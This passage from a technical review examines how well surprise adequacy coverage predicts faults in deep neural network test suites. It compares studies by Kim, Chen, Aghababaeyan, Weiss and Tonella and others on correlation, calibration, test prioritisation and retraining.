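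They used 1,000 buckets and the last hidden layer. After consulting Kim and colleagues about the bounds, they set *L* and *U* to the lowest and highest scores among all the test inputs, so no input fell outside them. All the correlations are rank correlations, and those in the table are for suites of 1,000 inputs. Where the table gives a range, it covers the results for different attacks. DSC does not apply to the steering models.

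| Model and data | LSC and adversarial share | LSC and mispredictions, ordinary inputs only | DSC and adversarial share | DSC and mispredictions, ordinary inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.01 to 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.05 | −0.40 to −0.21 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.74 to −0.69 | −0.05 |
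| VGG-19, ImageNet | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.20 to −0.01 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.06 to 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Dave, driving | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Chauffeur, driving | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.01 | – | – |
| DeepSpeech, speech | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

In the mixed suites, LSC had at least a moderate correlation (0.4 or more) with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine models. None of the five neuron-based criteria in the study did as well. Chen and colleagues concluded that comparing inputs with the training data is more promising than counting neurons. Kim and colleagues have since cited the study in support of surprise coverage.

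The evidence that higher coverage means more faults found is mixed. LSC did well on MNIST, one of the two CIFAR-10 networks, both steering models and speech, but it was close to useless on ImageNet and slightly misleading on CIFAR-100. DSC did well on only two of seven models. On CIFAR-100, suites with more adversarial examples had clearly lower DSC, so a tester who chose suites for high coverage would have picked those with fewer adversarial examples.

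Chen and colleagues found two explanations. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, many adversarial examples scored higher than ordinary images, but bucketing lost this information because their scores were so close together that they filled very few buckets, like the clustered attack in the example above. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the scores themselves were similar for adversarial and ordinary images. The researchers attribute this to the model's low accuracy (68%), since the score compares a misclassified input with training images of the wrong class.

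When the suites contain only ordinary inputs, almost all the relationships disappear. With 500 suites, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for statistical significance, so four of the seven DSC correlations are significantly positive. But the largest, 0.15, means that DSC accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the suites' ranking by mispredictions. LSC has one significant positive correlation, 0.12, and one significant negative correlation, −0.21.

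Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of mispredictions among ordinary inputs, which gives every suite a nearly equal share of them. This explanation fits MNIST, where the model gets about 13 images in 1,000 wrong. It fits ImageNet less well, since VGG-19 gets more than a third of those images wrong. Even so, random suites of 1,000 ImageNet images would mostly contain between 338 and 368 mispredictions, whereas the adversarial share of the mixed suites could be anything from 0% to 100%. Random suites of ordinary images are therefore a severe test of any criterion. They are also a realistic test, since a tester may have to choose between two such suites, and surprise coverage would give almost no help with that choice.

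The favourable results also depend on the upper bound. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with *U* lowered to exclude the top 10% of scores, as a tester might do to exclude irrelevant inputs, which is the bound's original purpose. On MNIST, the correlations for LSC dropped from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, they dropped from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. The example with the spread-out attack shows how a correlation can become negative. If *U* excluded all the adversarial images and left only the four lowest buckets, suites with 5, 10 and 15 adversarial images would have an expected coverage of 99%, 94% and 76%, because each adversarial image would take the place of an ordinary image that could have filled a bucket.

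### Distinct faults in ordinary images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted clusters of mispredictions instead of individual ones, and used no adversarial examples. They drew 60 random suites of each size for the same six combinations of model and dataset as in their diversity comparison, then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of clusters represented in the suite. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation over five suite sizes for four of the combinations, with geometric diversity for comparison.

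| Model and data | LSC | DSC | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | −0.05 to 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.12 to 0.32 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | −0.06 to 0.23 | −0.25 to 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 0.07 to 0.14 | −0.19 to 0.15 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

(Two of the printed values for LeNet-5 are doubtful. An LSC correlation of 0.28 has a p-value that would fit about 0.03, and the DSC correlation of 0.30 has one that would fit about 0.13.)

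With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and very few of the LSC and DSC values do. The researchers concluded that coverage and faults are not correlated. That seems right for DSC, whose correlations average close to zero. It may be slightly too strong for LSC, because 18 of its 20 correlations across these four models are positive, which would be unlikely if there were no relationship. But they average only about 0.1, which is too weak to help anyone choose a suite.

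Geometric diversity did better, though its average of about 0.3 is still weak on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. It may also have had an advantage because the researchers used VGG-16 features both to compute it and to form the clusters, so a suite with varied features might touch more clusters for that reason alone. They tested for a related problem by clustering the whole test set, including the images that the models got right. Suites that touched more of these general clusters did not find more faults, with correlations between −0.27 and 0.17, which makes the concern less serious but does not remove it.

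The definition of a fault affected the comparison. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues correlated diversity and coverage measures with the share of mispredictions and found no significant relationship for either. Diversity showed an advantage only when they counted clusters of mispredictions. This is plausible because a varied suite can contain more kinds of misprediction without containing more mispredictions overall. For LSC and DSC, however, changing the definition made little difference.

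### Coverage and robust models

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether models with higher coverage are harder to fool. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time. This gave 100 models, including the originals. They then measured the coverage that the standard test set achieved on each model.

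The researchers used two robustness measures. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes by a given amount, so a small constant suggests robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before the model's decision can change, so a high score is better. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of models.

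On MNIST, neither surprise measure correlated significantly with robustness. On CIFAR-10, LSA correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, so models on which the test set appeared more surprising tended to be less robust. The only positive result for any criterion was weak, and it was for strong neuron activation coverage. Retraining on examples from an attack that raised the surprise measures more did not make the model more robust.

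These results are evidence against using surprise coverage to certify a model, but we can learn little from them about test suites. Dong and colleagues kept the suite fixed and varied the model, whereas a tester usually has one model and varies the suite. Differences in LSC between models can also come from the scale of a layer's outputs, which need not affect any prediction. The surprise figures also may not be coverage as Kim and colleagues define it, because Dong and colleagues label them LSA and DSA, the names of the scores for single inputs.

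Yan and colleagues studied the link between coverage and model quality in 2020. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated their study and supported the view that quality does not rise with coverage. The replication is mainly about neuron coverage, so it adds little direct evidence on LSC or DSC.

### Calibrating coverage for one model

In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah, Briand and Lin took a different approach. They did not expect a given coverage percentage to mean the same thing for every model. Instead, they estimated for each model how coverage relates to the share of its faults that a suite finds, which they call the fault detection rate. The method has four steps:

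1. Collect the model's mispredictions on its own training set and sort them into clusters, using the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.
2. Draw many subsets of the training set, 300 of each size, and keep changing the size until the subsets' fault detection rates range from below 5% to above 95%. Compute the coverage and the fault detection rate of each subset.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the rate from coverage. The candidates are a straight line, a quadratic curve, an exponential curve and a regression tree, which divides the coverage range into intervals and predicts one rate for each.
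4. Compute the coverage of a new suite with the same settings, and read off the predicted rate along with an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time.

Testers can apply the last step before anyone labels the new inputs. If the predicted rate is too low, they can improve the suite first and avoid paying for labels they might not need.

The researchers tested the method with DSC, LSC, input distribution coverage and the mutation score on eight combinations of model and dataset, including ImageNet. The experiments took about 40 days of computing. They measured surprise coverage on the last hidden layer, using 1,000 buckets. They set the bounds from the scores of the training images, excluding each image from the comparison when scoring it.

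The mutation score can be calculated in several ways. The researchers made mutants by altering the trained model, for example by adding noise to its weights, switching off neurons or duplicating a layer. They discarded mutants that were too easy to detect or that no training image could detect. In their example, the test suite is four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original model classifies correctly. One mutant gets the first two wrong, and another gets all four wrong. If the score is the share of mutants killed, it is 100%, because the suite kills both. Another formula counts pairs of mutant and class. Two mutants and ten digit classes make 20 pairs, of which the suite kills five, so the score is 25%. A third formula averages the share of mutants that each image kills, which gives 75%. The mutation score therefore depends on arbitrary choices no less than surprise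 coverage does. The first two formulas also count an input only if the original model classifies it correctly, which a tester cannot know without a label, whereas surprise coverage needs no labels.

After calibration, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the actual ones on a large number of test subsets. They report *R*², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line, and the root mean square error, a typical size of the prediction error:

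| Measure | Lowest *R*² for any model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| DSC | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 0.18 |

LSC's predictions were inaccurate. DSC matched input distribution coverage but had nearly twice the error of the mutation score. An error of 0.17 is large in practice, because a suite predicted to find 70% of the faults could easily find 53% or 87%. *R*² can be high despite such errors, since predictions that were always 15 points too high would still lie on a straight line.

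At first sight, these results contradict those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found almost no relationship between DSC and the same kind of fault. The most likely reason is size. The subsets in *TEASMA* deliberately vary in size, and both coverage and the fault detection rate rise as a suite grows. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely buckets, each fault affects one image in 200, and an image's score is unrelated to whether it reveals a fault. Random suites would then have these expected values:

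| Suite size | Coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

If *C* is the expected coverage and *F* the expected share of faults found, the two are linked by

$$F \approx 1-(1-C)^{5}$$

The exponent is 5 because a random image is five times as likely to reveal a given fault as to land in a given bucket. A curve fitted to such suites would predict the fault detection rate very well, but only because coverage indirectly measures suite size. If each fault affected only one image in 1,000, the exponent would be 1 and the relationship would be nearly linear. So suite size alone could also explain why the researchers found strongly curved relationships whose shape varied from model to model.

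DSC may still contribute something in the real experiments. Settling this would require a comparison with a curve that predicts the rate from the number of inputs alone, but the headline results compare the four measures with each other. The failure of LSC need not count against the size explanation, even though LSC also rises as a suite grows. If a few extreme training images stretch its range, most scores fall into a few buckets, and LSC becomes a poor indicator of size as well.

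Calibration partly answers the objection that the scale of surprise coverage is arbitrary. A DSC of 46% means little on its own, but a team can use a prediction, with an interval around it, that the suite will find 70% of known faults. Different bounds would change both the percentage and the fitted curve, and the two changes would partly cancel. The settings still matter, because bounds that put most inputs into a few buckets discard information that the curve can't recover. The team also has to repeat the calibration whenever it updates the model.

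A more serious limitation is that the faults come from the training set. A network can fit its training images so closely that few mispredictions remain. A house-number classifier studied by Aghababaeyan and colleagues misclassified only 151 of about 73,000 training images, but 3,009 of about 26,000 test images. A curve based on so few training mispredictions may miss many of the faults that appear in testing. The method also assumes that the test inputs resemble the training data. Surprise coverage was meant to reward inputs that differ from that data, and the calibration gives no assurance for such inputs.

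### Why the results differ

The source of the inputs explains most of the difference between the favourable and unfavourable results at equal suite sizes. Chen and colleagues used the same models, settings and sizes for suites with and without adversarial inputs, and found strong correlations only in the suites with them. Their conclusions stayed the same when they used the share of mispredictions in the mixed suites as the outcome instead of the share of adversarial inputs, because most of the attacks succeeded.

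Suite size probably accounts for most of the gap between Aghababaeyan and colleagues' results and those in *TEASMA*. The two studies share a method for identifying faults, several datasets and one researcher, Lionel Briand. Besides suite size, they differ in other ways, including the bounds and the use of curves instead of rank correlations. But rank correlations can detect a curved relationship as long as it keeps rising, so the choice of statistic cannot explain why the relationship disappears.

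The definition of a fault matters less for surprise coverage than for diversity. With ordinary inputs and equal suite sizes, LSC and DSC had little or no relationship with faults, either in the study that counted mispredictions or in the one that counted clusters of mispredictions.

Surprise coverage remains largely untested on suites that differ from one another more than random samples of ordinary images do, but don't rely on adversarial examples. For example, a team testing a steering model might compare 1,000 frames from dry daytime roads with 1,000 that include rain, dusk and roadworks. Surprise coverage might predict faults better on such suites, and researchers could find out by varying the conditions while keeping the suite size fixed.

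The evidence is also limited to certain models and scores. Apart from one speech recogniser and two steering models, the experiments described here used image classifiers. None used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and none tested MDSC, which was missing from the code released with Kim and colleagues' article, according to *TEASMA*. Some recent work on coverage addresses other questions. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) compares six coverage measures on ten image models to see how they vary with network depth and the chosen settings, but does not examine how many faults the suites find.

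## What is lost when input scores become a suite score

A surprise score can predict a model's errors well even if the surprise coverage calculated from it does not. The score gives each input its own number, but coverage depends only on which buckets contain at least one input, so it loses much of the information that makes the score useful to a tester.

### Five buckets with known error rates

Suppose a tester uses five buckets and somehow knows how often the model errs on inputs in each: 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, from the least to the most surprising. The score is then an excellent guide to single inputs, because the model is 50 times as likely to err on an input in the top bucket as on one in the bottom bucket. The tester compares two suites of 100 inputs, one broad and one concentrated at the surprising end:

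| Bucket | Error rate | Broad suite: inputs | Expected errors | Concentrated suite: inputs | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | | 100 | 1.73 | 100 | 35 |

The broad suite has 100% coverage and the concentrated suite only 40%, yet the concentrated suite should reveal about 20 times as many mispredictions.

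Comparing the formulas shows where the information goes. If a suite has $m_i$ inputs in bucket *i*, and the model errs on a share $e_i$ of such inputs, then

$$\text{expected errors} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,e_i, \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[m_i>0]\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[m_i>0]$ equals 1 if the bucket contains an input and 0 if it is empty. Coverage therefore records only whether each bucket contains an input, and gives every bucket the same weight 1/*n* regardless of its error rate. The first input in bucket 1 and the first in bucket 5 each add 20 percentage points of coverage, but the one in bucket 1 adds 0.01 expected errors and the one in bucket 5 adds 0.5. Each further input in bucket 5 would add another 0.5 expected errors but no coverage.

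As a result, knowing the coverage of a 100-input suite tells the tester almost nothing about how many errors to expect:

| Coverage | Fewest expected errors | Most expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| 40% | 1.01 | 49.70 |
| 60% | 1.05 | 49.25 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 48.77 |
| 100% | 1.73 | 48.28 |

These are extremes, and suites drawn at random would differ much less. But the example also makes the favourable assumption that error rates rise steeply with surprise, which real error rates may not do. A tester who knew the error rates could weight the buckets accordingly, but estimating them requires labelled inputs, and one attraction of surprise coverage is that it needs no labels.

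### Class, realism and frequency in use

Because all classes share one set of buckets, a suite for a digit classifier could reach 100% coverage using only images that the model classifies as a 4. Counting the buckets separately for each class would give 50 targets for ten classes and five buckets, and the suite of 4s could cover at most five of them, or 10%. However, the number of targets can become very large. With 1,000 buckets and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, there would be 100,000 targets, ten times the number of images in the test set.

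Coverage also ignores how often inputs of each kind occur in use. Suppose that most of the inputs our five-bucket model receives are familiar:

| Bucket | Share of inputs in use | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| 2 | 6% | 2% | 12 |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 15 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 20% | 18 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 5 |

Of the 140 errors, 90 occur on the most familiar inputs because there are so many of those inputs. Only five occur in the top bucket, where the model's error rate is highest. This is a problem for raw surprise scores too, since a tester who examined only the most surprising inputs would miss most of the errors that users encounter. Whether that matters depends on the harm each error does. For a steering model, five errors in fog might be more serious than 90 small deviations on a clear road.

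Frequency also matters when a team wants to estimate accuracy. A suite with 20 inputs in each bucket would have an expected error rate of 15.6%, while the rate in use is 1.4%. The team can correct for this by weighting each bucket's observed error rate by its share of inputs in use and adding up the results. The buckets then serve as groups for sampling, and the number of inputs in each one matters again. In their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues describe a related method, DeepEST, which finds failures and estimates a model's accuracy and has versions that use LSA and DSA. They report that its estimates were accurate compared with those of existing sampling methods.

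Realism is harder to correct for, because a surprise score contains no information about it. A photograph taken in heavy rain and a picture of random static can fall in the same bucket, and either one covers it.

### Ordering inputs for labelling

The loss is easiest to measure when a team has many unlabelled inputs and wants to label the most useful ones first. Labelling can be expensive. *DeepGini* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2019) notes that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A good order puts mispredicted inputs near the front, so the team finds many of them even if it runs out of money halfway.

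Researchers usually grade an order by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). In these studies every misprediction counts as a separate fault. If there are *N* inputs and *F* mispredictions, and $r_j$ is the position of the *j*-th misprediction in the order, then

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{F} r_j}{N F}+\frac{1}{2N}$$

With ten inputs and mispredictions in positions 1 and 4, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20, or 80%. A random order gives 50% on average. A perfect order gives 1 − *F*/(2*N*), which is 90% here, so the highest possible APFD falls as the model's error rate rises.

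Surprise coverage is poorly suited to producing such an order. The total method ranks inputs by their own coverage, so all inputs within the bounds tie. The additional method ranks them by the new coverage they add, and there is none left to add after at most *n* picks. Feng and colleagues put tied inputs in random order. Inputs above the upper bound cover nothing and go to the end of the queue, although they are the most surprising.

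Suppose a pool of 1,000 images has 800, 100, 60, 30 and 10 images in the five buckets, which gives 24 expected mispredictions. The table compares three ways of ordering them:

| Order | Expected errors in the first 100 images | APFD |
|---|---|---|
| Most surprising first | 14 | 77% |
| Additional method | 3 | 51% |
| Random | 2.4 | 50% |

The additional method makes five useful picks, one from each bucket. After that, it has no basis for ranking an image with a 50% chance of error above one with a 1% chance.

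More buckets help, because highly surprising images are scarce and often have a narrow bucket to themselves, so the additional method picks many of them early. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set reached 460 DSC buckets. If a share *f* of the mispredictions is spread evenly through the first 460 picks and the rest are in random order, the APFD is about 0.48 + 0.5*f*. An APFD of 65% would mean that about a third of the mispredictions were among those 460 images. That is much better than chance, but the other two thirds would be scattered through more than 9,500 images. The tester could break the ties by surprise score, but then the raw score would determine most of the order.

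Feng and colleagues raised similar objections to coverage-based ordering in general. With one neuron-based criterion, which counts the most active neurons in each layer, about 1% of the tests were enough to reach the maximum coverage of the whole set. They proposed using the model's own output instead. Most classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each class. If $p_c$ is the number for class *c*, then

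$$\mathrm{DeepGini}(x)=1-\sum_{c}p_c^2$$

DeepGini scores each input as one minus the sum of its squared output probabilities and runs the highest-scoring inputs first. The score is 0.18 for an output of (0.9, 0.1) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so inputs with more evenly spread probabilities go first. In the reported experiments, DeepGini came close to the best possible order and outperformed the coverage-based methods, including those based on LSC and DSC.

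In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with 39 methods and 100 separately trained models for each dataset. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and IMDb (film reviews that a transformer classifies as positive or negative). They also added a simpler baseline, softmax confidence, which scores an input as 1 minus the largest softmax value.

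A later study replaced the original study's adversarial examples with corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. Many attacks stop changing an image once a wrong class has a slightly higher softmax value than the right one. DeepGini scores such an image as highly uncertain, so adversarial examples give it an unfair advantage. With corrupted MNIST images in the test set, DeepGini's APFD was 87.8%, compared with more than 98% in the original study with adversarial examples.

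The next table shows the average APFD on the ordinary test sets. The last row gives the approximate best possible value, calculated from the models' accuracy.

| Order | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw DSA | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Raw LSA | 87.5% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 55.8% |
| Raw MDSA | 89.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 65.8% |
| Softmax confidence | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
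| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Best possible | 99.6% | 95.1% | 84.6% | 91.9% |

With the additional method, both LSC and DSC had an APFD of only about 65% on the ordinary MNIST images, similar to what Feng and colleagues had found. Converting DSA scores into coverage therefore reduced their advantage over random order from about 42 points to 15. Weiss and Tonella elsewhere call the coverage versions "just mildly inferior" to the raw scores, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 27 points for DSA and 22 for LSA. They conclude that the raw scores often do better, but give exact figures for the coverage versions only in their supplementary data.

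The raw scores did worse than softmax confidence on all four ordinary test sets. On CIFAR-10, sorting by LSA was no better than shuffling the images. Softmax confidence was also much faster, ordering an MNIST test set in under two seconds. It did about as well as DeepGini. On IMDb the two put the reviews in the same order, because with only two classes both scores rise as the larger softmax value falls.

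Surprise scores are not redundant despite these results, because softmax values exist only for classifiers, not for steering models, and a classifier can give a high softmax value to a wrong answer. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* found smaller differences between the measures when it tested MNIST models on digits from a related collection. Raw DSA, softmax uncertainty and a Bayesian measure of uncertainty had APFDs between 88% and 94.8%. That study sorted the inputs by their DSA values without grouping them into buckets.

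### A wide range of surprise in retraining

In 2018, Kim and colleagues suggested a different use for surprise scores, which was to choose images for retraining a model. They suggested that images with a wide range of scores would be better for this than images with a narrow range. To test this, they drew 100 adversarial or synthetic images at random from each of four increasingly wide parts of the range, from the lowest quarter to the whole. They trained the model for five more epochs (passes through the data), measured its performance on all the altered images of the same kind, and repeated this 20 times.

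The full range gave the best average result in 13 of 23 combinations of model, score and kind of image, compared with about six expected if the range made no difference. The largest gain, given as 77.5% in the article's abstract, came from retraining the MNIST classifier against the FGSM attack with images chosen by DSA. That gain is relative to an accuracy of 15.60% on the attacked images after retraining with images from the lowest quarter. With images from the full range, accuracy was 27.69%, or 12 percentage points higher. (The article's text has 28.69%, but the 27.69% in its table matches the 77.5% gain.)

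The results for the same case are different with LSA, and different again in the 2023 study. The table gives accuracy after retraining on FGSM images. Before retraining, accuracy was 11.65% in the 2018 study and 12.29% in the 2023 study.

| Score and year | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, 2018 | 15.60% | 19.67% | 26.37% | 27.69% |
| LSA, 2018 | 25.81% | 28.45% | 29.66% | 23.70% |
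| DSA, 2023 | 24.57% | 28.03% | 27.67% | 28.86% |
| LSA, 2023 | 23.37% | 26.83% | 28.45% | 26.87% |

In 2018, the full range was the best choice with DSA and the worst with LSA. By 2023, the gain for DSA had shrunk to 4.3 points, a relative gain of about 17%.

Other results from 2018 suggest that something besides the range had a large effect. After retraining on C&W images, the MNIST classifier's accuracy was about 92.5% when the researchers chose the images by LSA and about 13% when they chose them by DSA, whichever range they used. In 2023 the corresponding figures were all between 11% and 17%. The 2018 gap of almost 80 points is unexplained, so differences of a few points between ranges are hard to interpret.

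The experiment also may not show that using surprise scores is better than ignoring them. The researchers drew the 100 images at random from each range, without spreading them evenly over the buckets. If few images score above the upper bound, drawing from the full range is almost the same as choosing from all the images at random, and the result would show only that leaving out surprising images is harmful. A separate group of randomly chosen images would have settled this.

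The 2023 article by Kim and colleagues reports that the full range was best in 39 of 66 combinations. Its tables contain only 63 combinations, because there were no JSMA images for CIFAR-100, and the full range was best in 36 of them. Both shares are close to 60%, again well above a quarter. But the results showed no consistent pattern across attacks and scores. For Dave-2, the full range was best in none of three cases in 2018 and in all six in 2023. For CIFAR-100, retraining did not raise accuracy against three of the four attacks, regardless of the range.

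Kim and colleagues therefore withdrew their strong claim. They wrote that surprise "alone likely is not enough to effectively guide retraining", and noted that the gains tended to be small even where the full range was best. They explained that an input with a high score is unlike the training data, but the model would not necessarily learn much from it, and other inputs may be more useful. They also suspected that the amount of earlier training matters, since almost any new example may help an undertrained model, while very few may help one that is already well trained.

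Weiss and Tonella compared surprise scores with random selection in their study of retraining. They ranked inputs by raw score and added the top ones to the training data. On test sets that included corrupted inputs, choosing by DSA raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points more than choosing at random. Softmax confidence had about the same advantage. On ordinary test sets, DSA's advantage was at most 0.24 points. These results are some evidence that surprise scores help in choosing training data, but the benefit is small and comes from selecting inputs with high scores, not from covering the range of scores.

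Surprise scores may also be impractical to compute for large datasets. In *Exploring ML testing in practice*, Song, Borg and colleagues (2022) worked with Axis Communications, whose products include camera systems that count people. A team there tried surprise scores as a guide to collecting more data, but chose another measure after comparing several, partly because the calculation did not scale to the company's datasets of 100,000 to 10 million images. Kim and colleagues later published their results on sampling the training data, which considerably reduces the computation needed.

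### Coverage as a target or stopping rule

A coverage percentage becomes riskier when a team has to reach a certain value. Low coverage can be a sign that the suite lacks unusual inputs, as long as nobody is trying to raise it. A team with a target has a reason to fill the empty buckets with whatever inputs take the least effort to produce, and these are rarely realistic photographs.

Synthetic images fill buckets quickly. In 2023 Kim and colleagues added 1,400 road scenes partly hidden by black rectangles to Dave-2's test set of 5,614 images. LSC rose from 38.8% to 55.4% and MDSC from 45.2% to 64.4%. Dirt on a camera lens might produce similar images, but coverage would have risen just as much if no camera could produce them. Kim and colleagues also describe SINVAD, a tool that searches a compressed space of images for ones with high surprise scores.

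A tester could even fill most of the range from a single photograph by gradually blending an ordinary road scene into random static and giving each blend to a steering model. The neurons' outputs change continuously with the pixels, and so do LSA and MDSA, because a steering model has no predicted class that could suddenly switch. If the road scene scores near the bottom of the range and the static scores above the top, the blends must pass through the scores in between. With enough steps, they would cover nearly all the buckets, except any skipped because pixel values are discrete. The suite would have almost full coverage but would test little besides the model's response to static.

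The upper bound is meant to exclude irrelevant images, but it only excludes images that score above it. It cannot exclude a picture that is half static and keep a photograph of a storm that has the same score. A team with a coverage target therefore needs a separate check on realism, such as a person looking at the images or a model trained to recognise valid ones.

Coverage has a different weakness as a rule for when to stop testing. In the five-bucket example, five inputs reach 100% coverage if each falls in a different bucket. The chance that the model gets all five right is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 37%, so a team that stopped there could see no errors even though the model fails on half the inputs in the top bucket.

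How many inputs a bucket needs depends on how rare an error the team wants to detect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the team would need 5 inputs in a bucket with a 50% error rate, 14 at 20%, 59 at 5%, 149 at 2% and 299 at 1%. Coverage counts a bucket as covered after one input. A team could require a minimum number per bucket instead, but even 59 inputs in each of 1,000 buckets would mean 59,000 labelled inputs, so it would have to use far fewer buckets.

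A lower target, such as 80%, does not solve the problem, because nobody has shown that any particular percentage is enough, and the coverage value depends on the bounds and the number of buckets. Stopping when coverage no longer rises is not much better. The plateau may only mean that the current data source has stopped producing new kinds of input, as when a team keeps recording the same road in the same weather.

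### Checking a suite for gaps

Surprise coverage is best used as a check for gaps. A suite with no inputs in the upper half of a sensible range is missing something, and a team can find this out before paying for labels. Neither accuracy on the existing inputs nor a count of images would reveal the gap. The broad suite in the five-bucket example would pass this check and still find few errors, so the check is useful mainly when a suite fails it.

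The check works best when the team compares the suite with inputs from real use. Weiss and Tonella point out that companies often record such inputs to improve the next version of a model. Suppose a range has ten buckets, recorded road scenes fall in the first seven, and the test suite covers the first four. Coverage is 40%, but recorded scenes fall in only three of the six empty buckets. The team can inspect the recorded scenes in buckets 5, 6 and 7 and add suitable ones to the suite. It has no evidence that realistic inputs exist in buckets 8 to 10, so it need not invent images to fill them.

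This comparison can't account for conditions missing from the recordings, such as snow if they were all made in one summer. Both sets of scores must also come from the same model and settings, so the team has to recompute both after retraining.

The team should also look at the number of inputs in each bucket, which coverage discards. A bucket with 2,000 recorded scenes and one test image counts as covered, but it is probably a gap. Counting separately for each class or setting makes the check more useful. Song and colleagues report that the people-counting team at Axis already measured accuracy separately for each scene, such as a shopping mall or square, because conditions differ so much between them. Surprise counts for each scene could show that all the unusual test images come from one badly lit entrance.
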